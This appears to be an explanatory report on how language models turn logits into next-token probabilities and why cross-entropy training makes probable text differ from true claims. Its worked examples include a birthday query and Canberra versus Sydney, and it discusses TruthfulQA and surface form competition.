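# Probable text and true text: what next-token prediction and reward training teach a language model

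## What a language model outputs and what it means for a claim to be true

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a passage, it computes how probable each word or piece of a word is as the next one, and it can write by repeating this step. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large models of this kind. Their developers first adjust the model until it predicts existing text well, then adjust it further using numerical rewards for its answers. The first step compares the model's output with what people have written, and the second compares it with whatever the reward measures. Neither step compares the output with the facts it describes, yet people constantly ask these systems factual questions and often get correct answers. How far probable text is also true, and why the two differ when they do, depends on the details of the training.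 Explaining this requires an exact account of what a model outputs and a definition of truth.

### One question and three dates

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, reports a small test. The researchers asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday in the form DD-MM (day, then month) and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts the model output "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which are wrong.

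A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it outputs a number for every token in its vocabulary, and separate software uses these numbers to pick the next token. The vocabulary is fixed in advance and usually has between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. Common English words mostly get a token each, but words in other languages are more often split. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words. A date like "03-07" might take three tokens, one each for the day, the hyphen and the month.

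The list of numbers is a probability distribution, usually called the next-token distribution, because every entry is positive and the entries add up to one. In the textbook's example, the word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against describing this as predicting the best next word. The model outputs "a measure, not a point", and choosing one word from that distribution is a separate step with its own rules.

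The same procedure also produces right answers. If someone asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability as the next token, because the training text contains many lists of questions followed by their answers and a great deal about Darwin. Once "Charles" is in the text, "Darwin" becomes highly probable. Nearly all the probability is on one name in this case, whereas the three different answers in three attempts at Kalai's birthday suggest that it was spread over many dates.

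### From scores to a text

The network does not compute probabilities directly. It first condenses the text so far into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length, and multiplying the two together entry by entry and adding up the products gives that token's score. Practitioners call these raw scores logits. A logit can be any number, negative ones included, so the scores cannot serve as probabilities yet. A function called the softmax converts them. For a vocabulary of n tokens with logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of token i is

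pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Because an exponential is never zero, every token has a probability above zero.

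In an invented example, the vocabulary holds only three tokens for the day of the month, "03", "15" and "01", and the model gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0 after the birthday question. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives the probabilities in the third column below. The last two columns show the probabilities at other settings of the temperature, which is explained shortly.

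| Token | Logit | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "03" | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.506 |
| "15" | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.307 |
| "01" | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0.186 |

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through nearly the same calculation for the opening "The dog chased", with "cat" at 0.659, "ball" at 0.242 and "car" at 0.099. Any of these words is acceptable because the sentence isn't about a particular dog, whereas a question about someone's birthday has exactly one right answer. The softmax does the same arithmetic in both cases, and the resulting list of probabilities doesn't show which kind of case it is.

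Most systems then draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. In the example, about two throws in three hit "03", and the rest hit something else. The model has finished computing the probabilities before the draw, which adds no information about language or birthdays. The same trained model produces the same logits every time it is given the same prompt, so three different dates can come from three random draws with no change in the probabilities.

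Temperature is a number, T, that reshapes the distribution before a token is drawn. The software divides every logit by T and then applies the softmax. A T below one sharpens the distribution and a T above one flattens it, as the table shows. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, and as T grows very large, all tokens become almost equally likely. Aboulalaâ writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set T to 1.0 by default for developers who call their models from other software, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek reports using 0.6 in its web interface. Systems also commonly discard the least probable tokens, because over a long text even unlikely tokens get drawn. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each draw, the chance of drawing at least one in 500 draws is very nearly 100%, and all the later text has to continue from it.

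Dividing all logits by the same positive number, the temperature, doesn't change their order. A low temperature makes the model's most probable token come up more often, but it can't make a different token the most probable. If the model's most probable answer to a factual question is a wrong date, lowering the temperature makes it give that date more often. Getting the same answer repeatedly at a low temperature is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

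After each draw the software adds the new token to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability, which multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens, each computed with all the earlier ones in place:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

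The bar means "given". In the invented example, the hyphen has probability 0.99 after "03", and "07" has probability 0.20 after "03-". The complete answer "03-07" then has probability 0.665 × 0.99 × 0.20, or about 0.13, so at temperature 1 the model would output it in roughly 13 of every 100 attempts. This 0.13 is the answer's text probability, which is the probability that the model gives to an exact string of tokens in a given context.

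The chain rule also makes these calculations feasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens, far too many to list, but a model can compute the probability of any one of them from just a hundred next-token distributions. Each factor is below one, so the product shrinks as the text gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token text has a probability of about 0.35 and a hundred-token text has a probability below 0.00003, whatever the text is about.

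A language model assigns a probability to "I don't know" in the same way as to any other string. Kalai and his colleagues added the words "If you know" to their question, which gave the model more text to condition on and may well have raised the probability of a refusal. But the model has no separate channel for reporting that it lacks the answer, so a refusal and the 366 possible dates must share the same total probability.

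### Where the probabilities come from

A network's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine the logits, and training consists of adjusting them. The first and longest stage is pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin liken it to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1951, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and learns the right answer after every miss. The training program runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it collected from the web, and at each position compares the model's distribution with the token that actually came next. It then changes the parameters slightly to make that token more probable, which reduces a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's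 summary of the birthday paper, points out that no statement in this text is labeled "true" or "false". Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but may not answer what it is asked. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model responded with a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, since such requests often appear in lists.

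Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant. They usually begin with instruction tuning, which is still next-token prediction, but on instructions paired with suitable responses, and the model learns to predict only the responses. Then they train on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Finally, they train on tasks whose results a program can check, mainly mathematics problems. The last two stages use a reward, which is a number assigned to an output, and training tries to raise the average reward. Post-training changes the model's parameters, and therefore which strings are probable, but the model still computes logits, and the softmax still turns them into a next-token distribution.

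### Sentences, claims and truth

The output "03-07" is a string of characters that is neither true nor false on its own. Even as a date it is ambiguous, since most British readers would take it for 3 July and most Americans for 7 March. Together with the question and the requested format, it amounts to the claim that Kalai's birthday is 3 July.

A claim is what a sentence says about the world, however it is worded. Philosophers would call it a proposition, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise distinguishes sentences, which belong to a particular language, from propositions, which do not. One claim can appear in many strings. "His birthday is July 3", "He was born on the third of July" and the German "Er hat am 3. Juli Geburtstag" are different sequences of tokens, and a model will give each a different probability, but they are true or false together. The same string can also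 make different claims depending on context. "It is raining" may be true in Bergen and false in Cairo at the same moment. It is therefore convenient to apply "true" to claims first, and to call a sentence true when the claim it expresses is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* describes this as an approach a philosopher might adopt, though there is little agreement among philosophers about what the primary bearers of truth are.

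As a working definition, a claim is true if things are as it describes them. The idea is at least as old as Aristotle, and medieval logicians put it as "as it signifies, so it is". In the twentieth century the logician Alfred Tarski required any adequate theory of truth to imply, for each sentence of a language, a statement of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Likewise, the claim behind "03-07" is true if and only if Kalai's birthday is 3 July. This condition doesn't depend on any speaker, text or probability. If a thousand web pages gave 3 July as the date, the claim would still be false, although a model trained on those pages would very probably repeat it.

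Philosophers disagree about what lies behind this definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006), correspondence theorists hold that a true belief corresponds to a fact. Coherence theorists hold that a true belief is part of a coherent system of beliefs, and the pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce tied truth to the end of inquiry. Even the coherence theory does not equate truth with fitting in with a large body of text, because a coherent system must at least be consistent, and the web contradicts itself on almost everything that people argue about. This report does not need to settle the dispute. It concerns what makes a claim true, and any plausible theory would count a wrong birthday as wrong. Vague claims and matters of taste are harder to fit under the definition, but researchers who count a model's errors can mostly avoid them by asking questions with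 a single right answer, as OpenAI does when it sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions.

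## What next-token training rewards

Anyone who counts a model's errors has to know the right answers. Pretraining needs no such person, because the training program scores the model on something else. At each position in a training text, the score depends on a single number, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss on that token is minus the logarithm of this probability:

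loss = −log P(actual next token | text so far)

Loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. If the model gave a token a probability of 1, the loss is 0. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.693 nats, and at 0.01 it is 4.605. Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and treat each city's name as one token. If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.99, the loss at that position is 0.01. If another text has "Sydney" in the same place and the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.01, the loss there is 4.605, even though Canberra is the capital.

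### From one token to a corpus

The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. By the chain rule, a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the loss on a text equals minus the logarithm of its probability. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105 nats per token and 1.05 nats in total, which is minus the logarithm of 0.35. In their MIT lecture notes, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) define the loss this way and add that the same definition covers the probability of a response given a question.

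The average over a corpus of n tokens is

L = −(1/n) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

The sum in brackets is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the entire corpus. The parameters with the lowest loss are therefore the ones that make the corpus most probable, and statisticians call the search for them maximum likelihood estimation. "Likelihood" here means the probability of the data under the model, not the probability that the statements in the data are true.

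### Seventy per cent Canberra

In an invented corpus, the words "The capital of Australia is" occur many times. "Canberra" comes next in 70% of cases and "Sydney" in the other 30%. Write fᵢ for the frequency with which token i came next and pᵢ for the model's probability. Grouping equal tokens together, the average loss after these words is

L = −(f₁ log p₁ + f₂ log p₂ + …)

This is the cross-entropy between the corpus's frequencies and the model's probabilities. The table gives its value for five models that split all their probability between the two cities.

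| Probability of "Canberra" | Loss where the text has "Canberra" | Loss where the text has "Sydney" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.204 | 0.357 | 0.950 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |

The model that matches the corpus has the lowest loss, 0.611 nats, and the model that gives the true answer, Canberra, 99% probability has the highest, 1.389. Even a model that swaps the two frequencies, and so gives Sydney the higher probability, has a lower loss than that. Compared with the matching model, the 99% model's loss is 0.347 nats lower in 70% of cases and 3.401 nats higher in the other 30%.

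"Canberra" is the most probable token at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, so at a very low temperature all three models would give the correct capital every time, and a count of right answers would rank them equally. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, an essay from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, points out that accuracy and loss can even rise together. This happens when a model gets some answers right that it had narrowly missed, while becoming more confident in its worst mistakes.

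To see why no other value could beat 0.7, split the cross-entropy in two. With Σ for a sum over all tokens,

−Σ fᵢ log pᵢ = −Σ fᵢ log fᵢ + Σ fᵢ log(fᵢ / pᵢ)

The sum −Σ fᵢ log fᵢ is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token is in the corpus. Training the model can't change it because it depends only on corpus frequencies. The remaining term, Σ fᵢ log(fᵢ / pᵢ), is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the corpus. It is never negative. For any positive x, log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = pᵢ / fᵢ shows that minus the divergence is at most Σ (pᵢ − fᵢ) over the tokens that occur. That sum is at most zero because the frequencies add up to one and the probabilities add up to at most one. The divergence is zero only if every pᵢ equals fᵢ. In the example, the entropy is 0.611 and the model at 99% has a divergence of 0.778,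 for a total of 1.389.

The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each possible next token a probability equal to how often it follows the preceding text in the corpus. At temperature 1, such a model answers "Sydney" three times in ten. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Williamson (2026) suggests a similar rough picture of a base model, in which it lies, insults or lapses into gibberish about as often as the part of the internet it was trained on.

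In forecasting theory, a penalty is strictly proper if a forecaster can minimise it, on average, only by stating the true probabilities. The log loss is strictly proper, and Aboulalaâ notes that it is essentially the only such penalty that depends only on the probability given to the event that occurred. It therefore pushes a model towards calibration about next tokens. To minimise its average loss on this corpus, a model has to give "Sydney" a probability of 30%.

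### How one update moves the probabilities

Training approaches the minimum in small steps. The gradient of the loss is the list of its rates of change with respect to each adjustable number, and a small move against the gradient lowers the loss. For the logits it has a simple form. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

where n is now the size of the vocabulary. If the logit zⱼ rises by a tiny amount, the second term on the right rises by pⱼ times that amount. The loss on a single token therefore changes at the rate pⱼ − 1 when token j is the one that came next, and at the rate pⱼ when it isn't. Averaged over the corpus, this becomes

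∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − fⱼ

or predicted minus observed frequency.

If both logits start at 0, each city has a probability of 0.5. The gradient is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 for "Canberra" and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for "Sydney". A step against the gradient, with a step size (the learning rate) of 1, moves the logits to 0.2 and −0.2. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.599 and 0.401, and the average loss drops from 0.693 to 0.633. A second step raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.646. The steps get smaller as this probability converges to 0.7.

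If the model starts with a probability of 0.99 for "Canberra", the gradient for that answer is 0.99 − 0.7 = 0.29, and one step of the same size lowers its probability to 0.982. The same rule raises the probability of the true answer in a model that starts at 50/50.

A real training program changes the network's parameters, not the logits directly. Every context shares those parameters, so an update for one context also shifts the probabilities in others. The program processes text in small batches, where each "Canberra" moves the logits one way and each "Sydney" moves them the other. It never computes the 70% corpus frequency, which affects the logits only through the average of many such updates.

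Most contexts longer than a few words occur just once, so a model has to estimate what could have followed from other, similar contexts. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) tested such estimates on English passages for which about 40 people per context had each supplied a next word. It compared their answers with words sampled from models, using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no word in common. (The 99% model above is at a distance of 0.29 from its corpus.) Answers from two separate groups of the participants were 0.42 apart on average. The small version of GPT-2 was 0.64 from the human answers, and the much larger BLOOM was 0.61. ChatGPT was further away, at 0.76, though post-training had already altered its probabilities. These figures are weak evidence about current base models, because the models tested are several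 years old and the volunteers did not write the training text. They are still a reason not to treat the mathematical minimum as a description of any actual model.

### Where the world enters the formula

The loss L is calculated from the model's probabilities and the corpus's frequencies, and no term in the objective "refers to the world", as Aboulalaâ puts it. Australia's choice of capital affects L only through those frequencies, which depend on what people wrote and which of their texts the developers collected. If Australia moved its capital to Sydney tomorrow, L would stay the same until texts about the move entered the corpus. The same texts would change L just as much if the move had never happened.

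Because of the logarithm, the loss on a token that occurs grows without limit as the probability the model gave it approaches zero. A model that gave "Sydney" one chance in a million would incur a loss of 13.8 nats at every occurrence and about 4.1 nats on average in the example. A probability of exactly zero would make the average infinite, even if only one text in a billion had "Sydney" there. To keep its average loss finite, the model must therefore give some probability to any mistake that people sometimes write down.

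Next-token training penalises a model far less for giving probability to text that nobody wrote than for giving almost none to text that people did write. Suppose "Melbourne" never follows these words in the corpus, and a model gives it 1% while dividing the other 99% between Canberra and Sydney in the right proportion. The average loss rises by only 0.01 nats. The divergence weights each logarithm by the corpus frequency fᵢ, so a token with a frequency of zero contributes nothing, and the whole increase comes from the probability that the other tokens lose. Aboulalaâ thinks this asymmetry is part of what lets models write new sentences, since a smooth function that covers every training text will also give some probability to nearby texts. Lopez-Paz is more critical and argues that it favours hedging across everything in the data over committing to a definite rule.

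The loss is also the same for a false token and a true but unexpected one if the model gives them the same probability. Suppose a model gives 0.01 to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and 0.01 to the surname of a lottery winner in an accurate news report. The loss is 4.605 nats for each, and training pushes both logits up equally. Someone wins a lottery every day, as Lopez-Paz observes, so a model that treated improbable reports as false would often be wrong. Much of the loss doesn't concern facts at all. In ordinary text, "The capital of Australia is" may well continue with "not" or "a", and a model that put nearly all its probability on "Canberra" would have a high loss on either word.

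### From Shannon's letters to transformers

This way of modelling language has excluded truth by design from the start. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) studied how efficiently a system such as the telegraph could transmit messages. He granted that messages often have meaning but called it "irrelevant to the engineering problem", because the system has to work for every message someone might send. The frequency of letters and sequences did matter to him, because using short codes for common ones saves time. Telegraphers already used a single dot for E, the most common letter in English.

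To show how much of English such frequencies capture, Shannon generated imitations of it. Letters drawn with equal probability gave strings like "XFOML". When each letter depended on the two before it, he got near-words such as "GROCID" and "DEMONSTURES". To make each word depend on the one before it, Williamson explains, Shannon opened a book at random, read until he found the current word, copied the word after it, and repeated the process with the new word. The result begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Any few words in a row look like English, but the passage isn't about anything.

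An n-gram model predicts each symbol from a fixed number of preceding ones, using counts of short sequences. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon calculated how much more context helps. With 26 equally probable letters, the uncertainty about the next letter is 4.70 bits. Knowing the letter frequencies reduces it to 4.14, knowing the previous letter to 3.56, and knowing the previous two to about 3.3. He had no tables for longer sequences, so he asked human readers to guess the next letter, drawing on their knowledge of English. In one round, the reader guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly on the first attempt, with most errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. From trials with up to 100 letters of context, Shannon estimated the entropy of English at roughly one bit per letter. The ideal predictor in his analysis guesses letters in order of their conditional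 frequency, the same standard that the cross-entropy loss sets for a language model.

Counting sequences remained useful for decades. Machine translation developers used tables of five-word sequences, one of which covered more than a billion sequences found on the web in 2006. But counting fails for longer contexts because nearly all of them are new. When Williamson wrote his lecture notes, Google found no page containing the three-word phrase "tickled an echidna". A plain table of counts gives an unseen sequence a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite if that sequence ever turns up.

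Transformers, the neural networks inside current language models, replace the table with a function that has adjustable parameters. Contexts with similar continuations get similar vectors, so what a model learns from one context carries over to similar contexts that never occurred in training. The objective is still essentially that of Shannon's game. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the loss of four models, the largest with eight billion parameters, on text from the web. With 100 characters of context, the loss per character was within the bounds Shannon derived from his human readers. It kept falling up to about 10,000 characters, which means that words from several pages back still help to predict the next one.

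Developers also found that the loss falls predictably as models grow. Williamson gives the usual form of this scaling law as

L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. L∞ is the entropy of the text. A larger model or more data of the same kind shrinks the other two terms, which brings the model's probabilities closer to the corpus's frequencies, including the frequencies of its errors.

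### Text that people wrote to be true

Most people who state a fact in writing believe it, and most who name the capital of Australia get it right. Predicting what people write is therefore nearly the same as predicting the facts for a good deal of text. Williamson takes a proof from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry* and hides one symbol. A mathematician can tell from the form of the sentence that the symbol must stand for a point, but has to know some geometry and have read the previous page to be almost certain which point. Knowledge of the subject lowers the loss here, and Williamson concludes that a system that predicts text very well must have some sort of understanding.

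This example depends on the text being a sound proof. Where writers make mistakes, knowledge of their mistakes lowers the loss in the same way. Suppose that half of the Canberra and Sydney texts come from encyclopedias, which always have "Canberra", and half from forum posts, which have "Canberra" in 40% of cases and "Sydney" in 60%. The overall split is still 70 to 30. A model that gives the same probabilities in both kinds of text can't get its average loss below 0.611 nats. A model that uses earlier words to tell them apart can give "Canberra" a probability of 100% in encyclopedias, for a loss of zero, and 40% in forum posts, for an average loss of 0.673 nats. Its overall average is then 0.337 nats. Its probabilities now reflect which source is more reliable, which is a real gain in knowledge, but to reach the lowest loss it must still give "Sydney" the higher probability in forum posts.

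Probable text is correlated with true text, and the strength of the correlation depends on the corpus. If the corpus had "Sydney" in 70% of cases, the formulas above would stay the same, and the best model would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.7. Developers can strengthen the correlation by including more encyclopedias and fewer forum posts, but this only changes the frequencies the model has to match. The loss still has no term for truth. The pattern of the errors may matter as well as their number, because true answers often follow from rules that also help predict other text, whereas scattered mistakes have to be learned one by one. Researchers have examined this difference by training models on corpora with contradictory answers.

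## How the probability of a sentence differs from the probability that it is true

If 60% of the posters on a forum write that Australia's capital is Sydney, the model with the lowest loss on their answers gives "Sydney" a probability of 60%. This is a text probability, P(s | c), the probability of a string s in a context c. The probability that Sydney is the capital is close to zero, since the capital is Canberra. The text probabilities of all the complete strings that could follow c add up to one.

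A claim probability is P(C is true | E), where C is a claim and E is a body of evidence. It measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim, so it changes with the evidence even when the fact itself is settled, as with Australia's capital. Claim probabilities follow rules that come from what the claims mean: the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one, two sentences that make the same claim have the same probability, and a claim is at least as probable as any claim that implies it. Text probabilities need not follow any of these rules, because the softmax divides probability among tokens without information about which strings agree with or contradict each other.

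### Rare truths and popular falsehoods

Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets, and a newspaper prints the winning number correctly 99% of the time, with its misprints spread evenly over the other numbers. Just before the number appears, an ideal model of the newspaper's text gives each possible number a probability of one in ten million. The paper then prints 4,827,113. The probability that this ticket would win and be reported correctly was 0.99 in ten million, and the probability that another ticket would win and be misprinted as this one was 0.01 in ten million. The claim that ticket 4,827,113 won is therefore 99% likely to be true, even though the model gave that number a probability of only one in ten million.

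Very obvious truths can also be improbable as text. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) mention this reporting bias in *Surface Form Competition*. A model learns what people are likely to write, and people seldom write what everybody knows. Hardly anyone writes "Australia has a capital". Sentences that name the capital are far more common, even though each one implies that Australia has a capital.

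A popular falsehood is a probable sentence that makes a false claim. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test for such falsehoods. It has 817 questions on subjects that many people are wrong about, such as what happens to someone who cracks their knuckles a lot. They used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are probable because people often write them. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family, as one would expect if larger models match the errors in the corpus more closely.

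The test shows that this failure happens but not how common it is, because the researchers dropped many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly. The pattern is also specific to models of that period. In 2023 OpenAI reported that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and that post-training with human feedback improved its score a great deal. Later scores are hard to interpret because the questions and answers have been on the web since 2021, and newer models have probably trained on them.

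### Novels and mistaken speakers

A false sentence is sometimes the right continuation. If a contestant in a quiz show transcript has already placed Toronto in the United States and begins an answer with "The capital of Australia is", the best prediction for the next word may well be "Sydney". A correct transcript only has to be right about what the contestant said, even if the contestant is wrong about Australia. The same applies to a novel in which a ship's doctor blames scurvy on damp air.

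For an ideal model, the probability of a text is the probability that this document continues with those words, not the probability that what the words assert is true. Lopez-Paz cites a description of language models as "fiction machines", which follow the needs of the story in their training data and in the prompt. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) makes the stronger claim that true and false continuations are draws from the same distribution and that nothing in the procedure separates them. This is correct as a description of sampling, but it doesn't imply that true and false continuations have similar probabilities, or that the network computes them in the same way.

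### Longer texts and negated ones

Adding words to a text never makes it more probable, but it makes the text less likely to be true only if the new words add a claim that could be false. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has 144 entries. If a model gives each correct entry a probability of 0.99, the whole table has a probability of 0.99¹⁴⁴, or about 0.24, even though every entry is certainly true. A one-word false answer with a probability of 0.30 is more probable than the table. When a text makes a series of uncertain claims, both probabilities can fall as it gets longer. Ten independent claims that are each 90% likely to be true have a 35% chance of all being true.

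Negation causes a different problem. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, gave the small model SmolLM2-135M the openings "A computer is not an" and "A computer is an". The word "airplane" had a probability of 0.0055 after the first and about 0.00003 after the second. The model favoured the true sentence by a factor of nearly 170, but both probabilities are tiny because many other words could follow either opening. They come from separate distributions, each of which sums to one, so neither probability constrains the other.

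Richardson and his colleagues therefore rescaled the probabilities using an estimate of how many plausible words compete for each position, which was 53 after the negated opening and 61 after the other. "Airplane" then got 0.58 after the negated opening and 0.001 after the other. The rescaled numbers are easier to interpret, but they measure whether a word is an acceptable continuation, not whether the sentence is true. The probability that a computer is not an airplane is 1, not 0.58. When they tested pretrained models on sets of sentences that ought to agree with or exclude each other, the models did poorly, and larger models did worse than smaller ones on some of these tests.

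### One answer in several wordings

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it gives these probabilities to complete answers:

| Answer | Text probability | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.20 | Canberra is the capital |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.20 | Canberra is the capital |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.20 | Canberra is the capital |
| "Sydney" | 0.25 | Sydney is the capital |
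| All other strings | 0.15 | Various |

The most probable string is "Sydney", which is false, while 60% of the probability lies on the true answer. At temperature 1 the model gives the true answer in six attempts out of ten. At a temperature near zero it says "Sydney" every time. To find the answer that the model favours, one has to add up the probabilities of all the strings that make the same claim:

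P(model claims C | c) = Σ P(s | c), over all strings s that express C in context c

This sum is a third quantity, the probability that the model will make the claim in some wording. It equals the probability that the claim is true only if the model is well calibrated. Researchers also group answers by meaning to measure a model's confidence.

Holtzman and colleagues named the effect surface form competition. They noticed it in multiple-choice tests, where the usual method was to compute the text probability of each option and pick the highest. In one question, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options for what he should use are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put much of its probability on "Bathtub", which is a good answer but isn't on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little of what remains, so "Puddle" can have the highest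 probability of the four. Similarly, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but the order reversed when the researchers changed "USA" to "U.S. of A."

Their remedy divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral opening such as "the answer is:".

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | neutral opening)

In an invented example, "U.S. of A." has a probability of 0.0001 after the question and 0.0000001 after the neutral opening, while "Canada" has 0.02 and 0.002. After the question, "Canada" is 200 times as probable as "U.S. of A." But "U.S. of A." is 1,000 times as probable after the question as after the neutral opening, and "Canada" is only 10 times as probable, so "U.S. of A." gets the higher score.

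The next table gives the largest GPT-3 model's percentage accuracy on four of the tests that Holtzman and his colleagues used. The middle column shows its accuracy with another common correction, which averages the log probability over an option's tokens so that long options aren't penalized for their length.

| Test | Text probability | Average per token | Ratio to neutral opening |
|---|---|---|---|
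| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

Every column uses the same model and the same probabilities, but accuracy on OpenBookQA varies by almost 25 points depending on how an answer is read from them. The ratio did best on most of the researchers' tests but worst in two of these four rows, so it can't be a general method for converting the probability of a text into the probability that its claim is true.

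Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found another weakness in the ratio. An answer that fits many different questions has a high probability after the neutral opening, so the ratio gives it a lower score. They also showed that competition between wordings can't change the answer if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if every one of those strings meant "puddle", its total would reach only 0.45, and the choice would stay the same. If the Canberra question listed only "Canberra" and "Sydney", the gap would be 0.05 and the remainder 0.55, so the result could easily change.

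Listing the options in the prompt and adding an example or two concentrates the probability on those options. With two examples, competition between wordings could have affected at most 5% of the answers from instruction-tuned models. Accuracy did not always improve, and it fell sharply for some base models, including one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. Competition between wordings therefore explains some wrong answers, but some models choose the wrong option even when the listed options have almost all the probability.

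Wording still affects small models in more recent work. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gave a model with one billion parameters a school science test with reworded answer options. The model rejected the correct option when it was worded "charge of -3" but accepted it as "negative three charge". On other questions, rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one, so it didn't consistently raise the score.

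Adding up the probabilities of different wordings also assumes that we can tell which strings make the same claim. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases usually differ slightly in meaning, and that there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to give them similar probabilities. For example, a whirlpool bath is not quite the same thing as a bathtub. Whether the difference matters depends on the question, and the probabilities alone don't show whether it does.

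### Why the most probable text is dull

For a longer text, the most probable string is a poor choice even when truth doesn't matter. Aboulalaâ explains this with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and their combined probability is 13%. The number of heads is between 85 and 95 in 94% of cases.

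The entropy of this coin, which is its average loss under a perfect model, is 0.325 nats per toss. A sequence with 90 heads has a loss of exactly 0.325 per toss, while 100 heads have only 0.105. The typical set consists of the sequences s of length n whose loss per toss is close to the entropy H:

| −(1/n) log P(s) − H | ≤ ε

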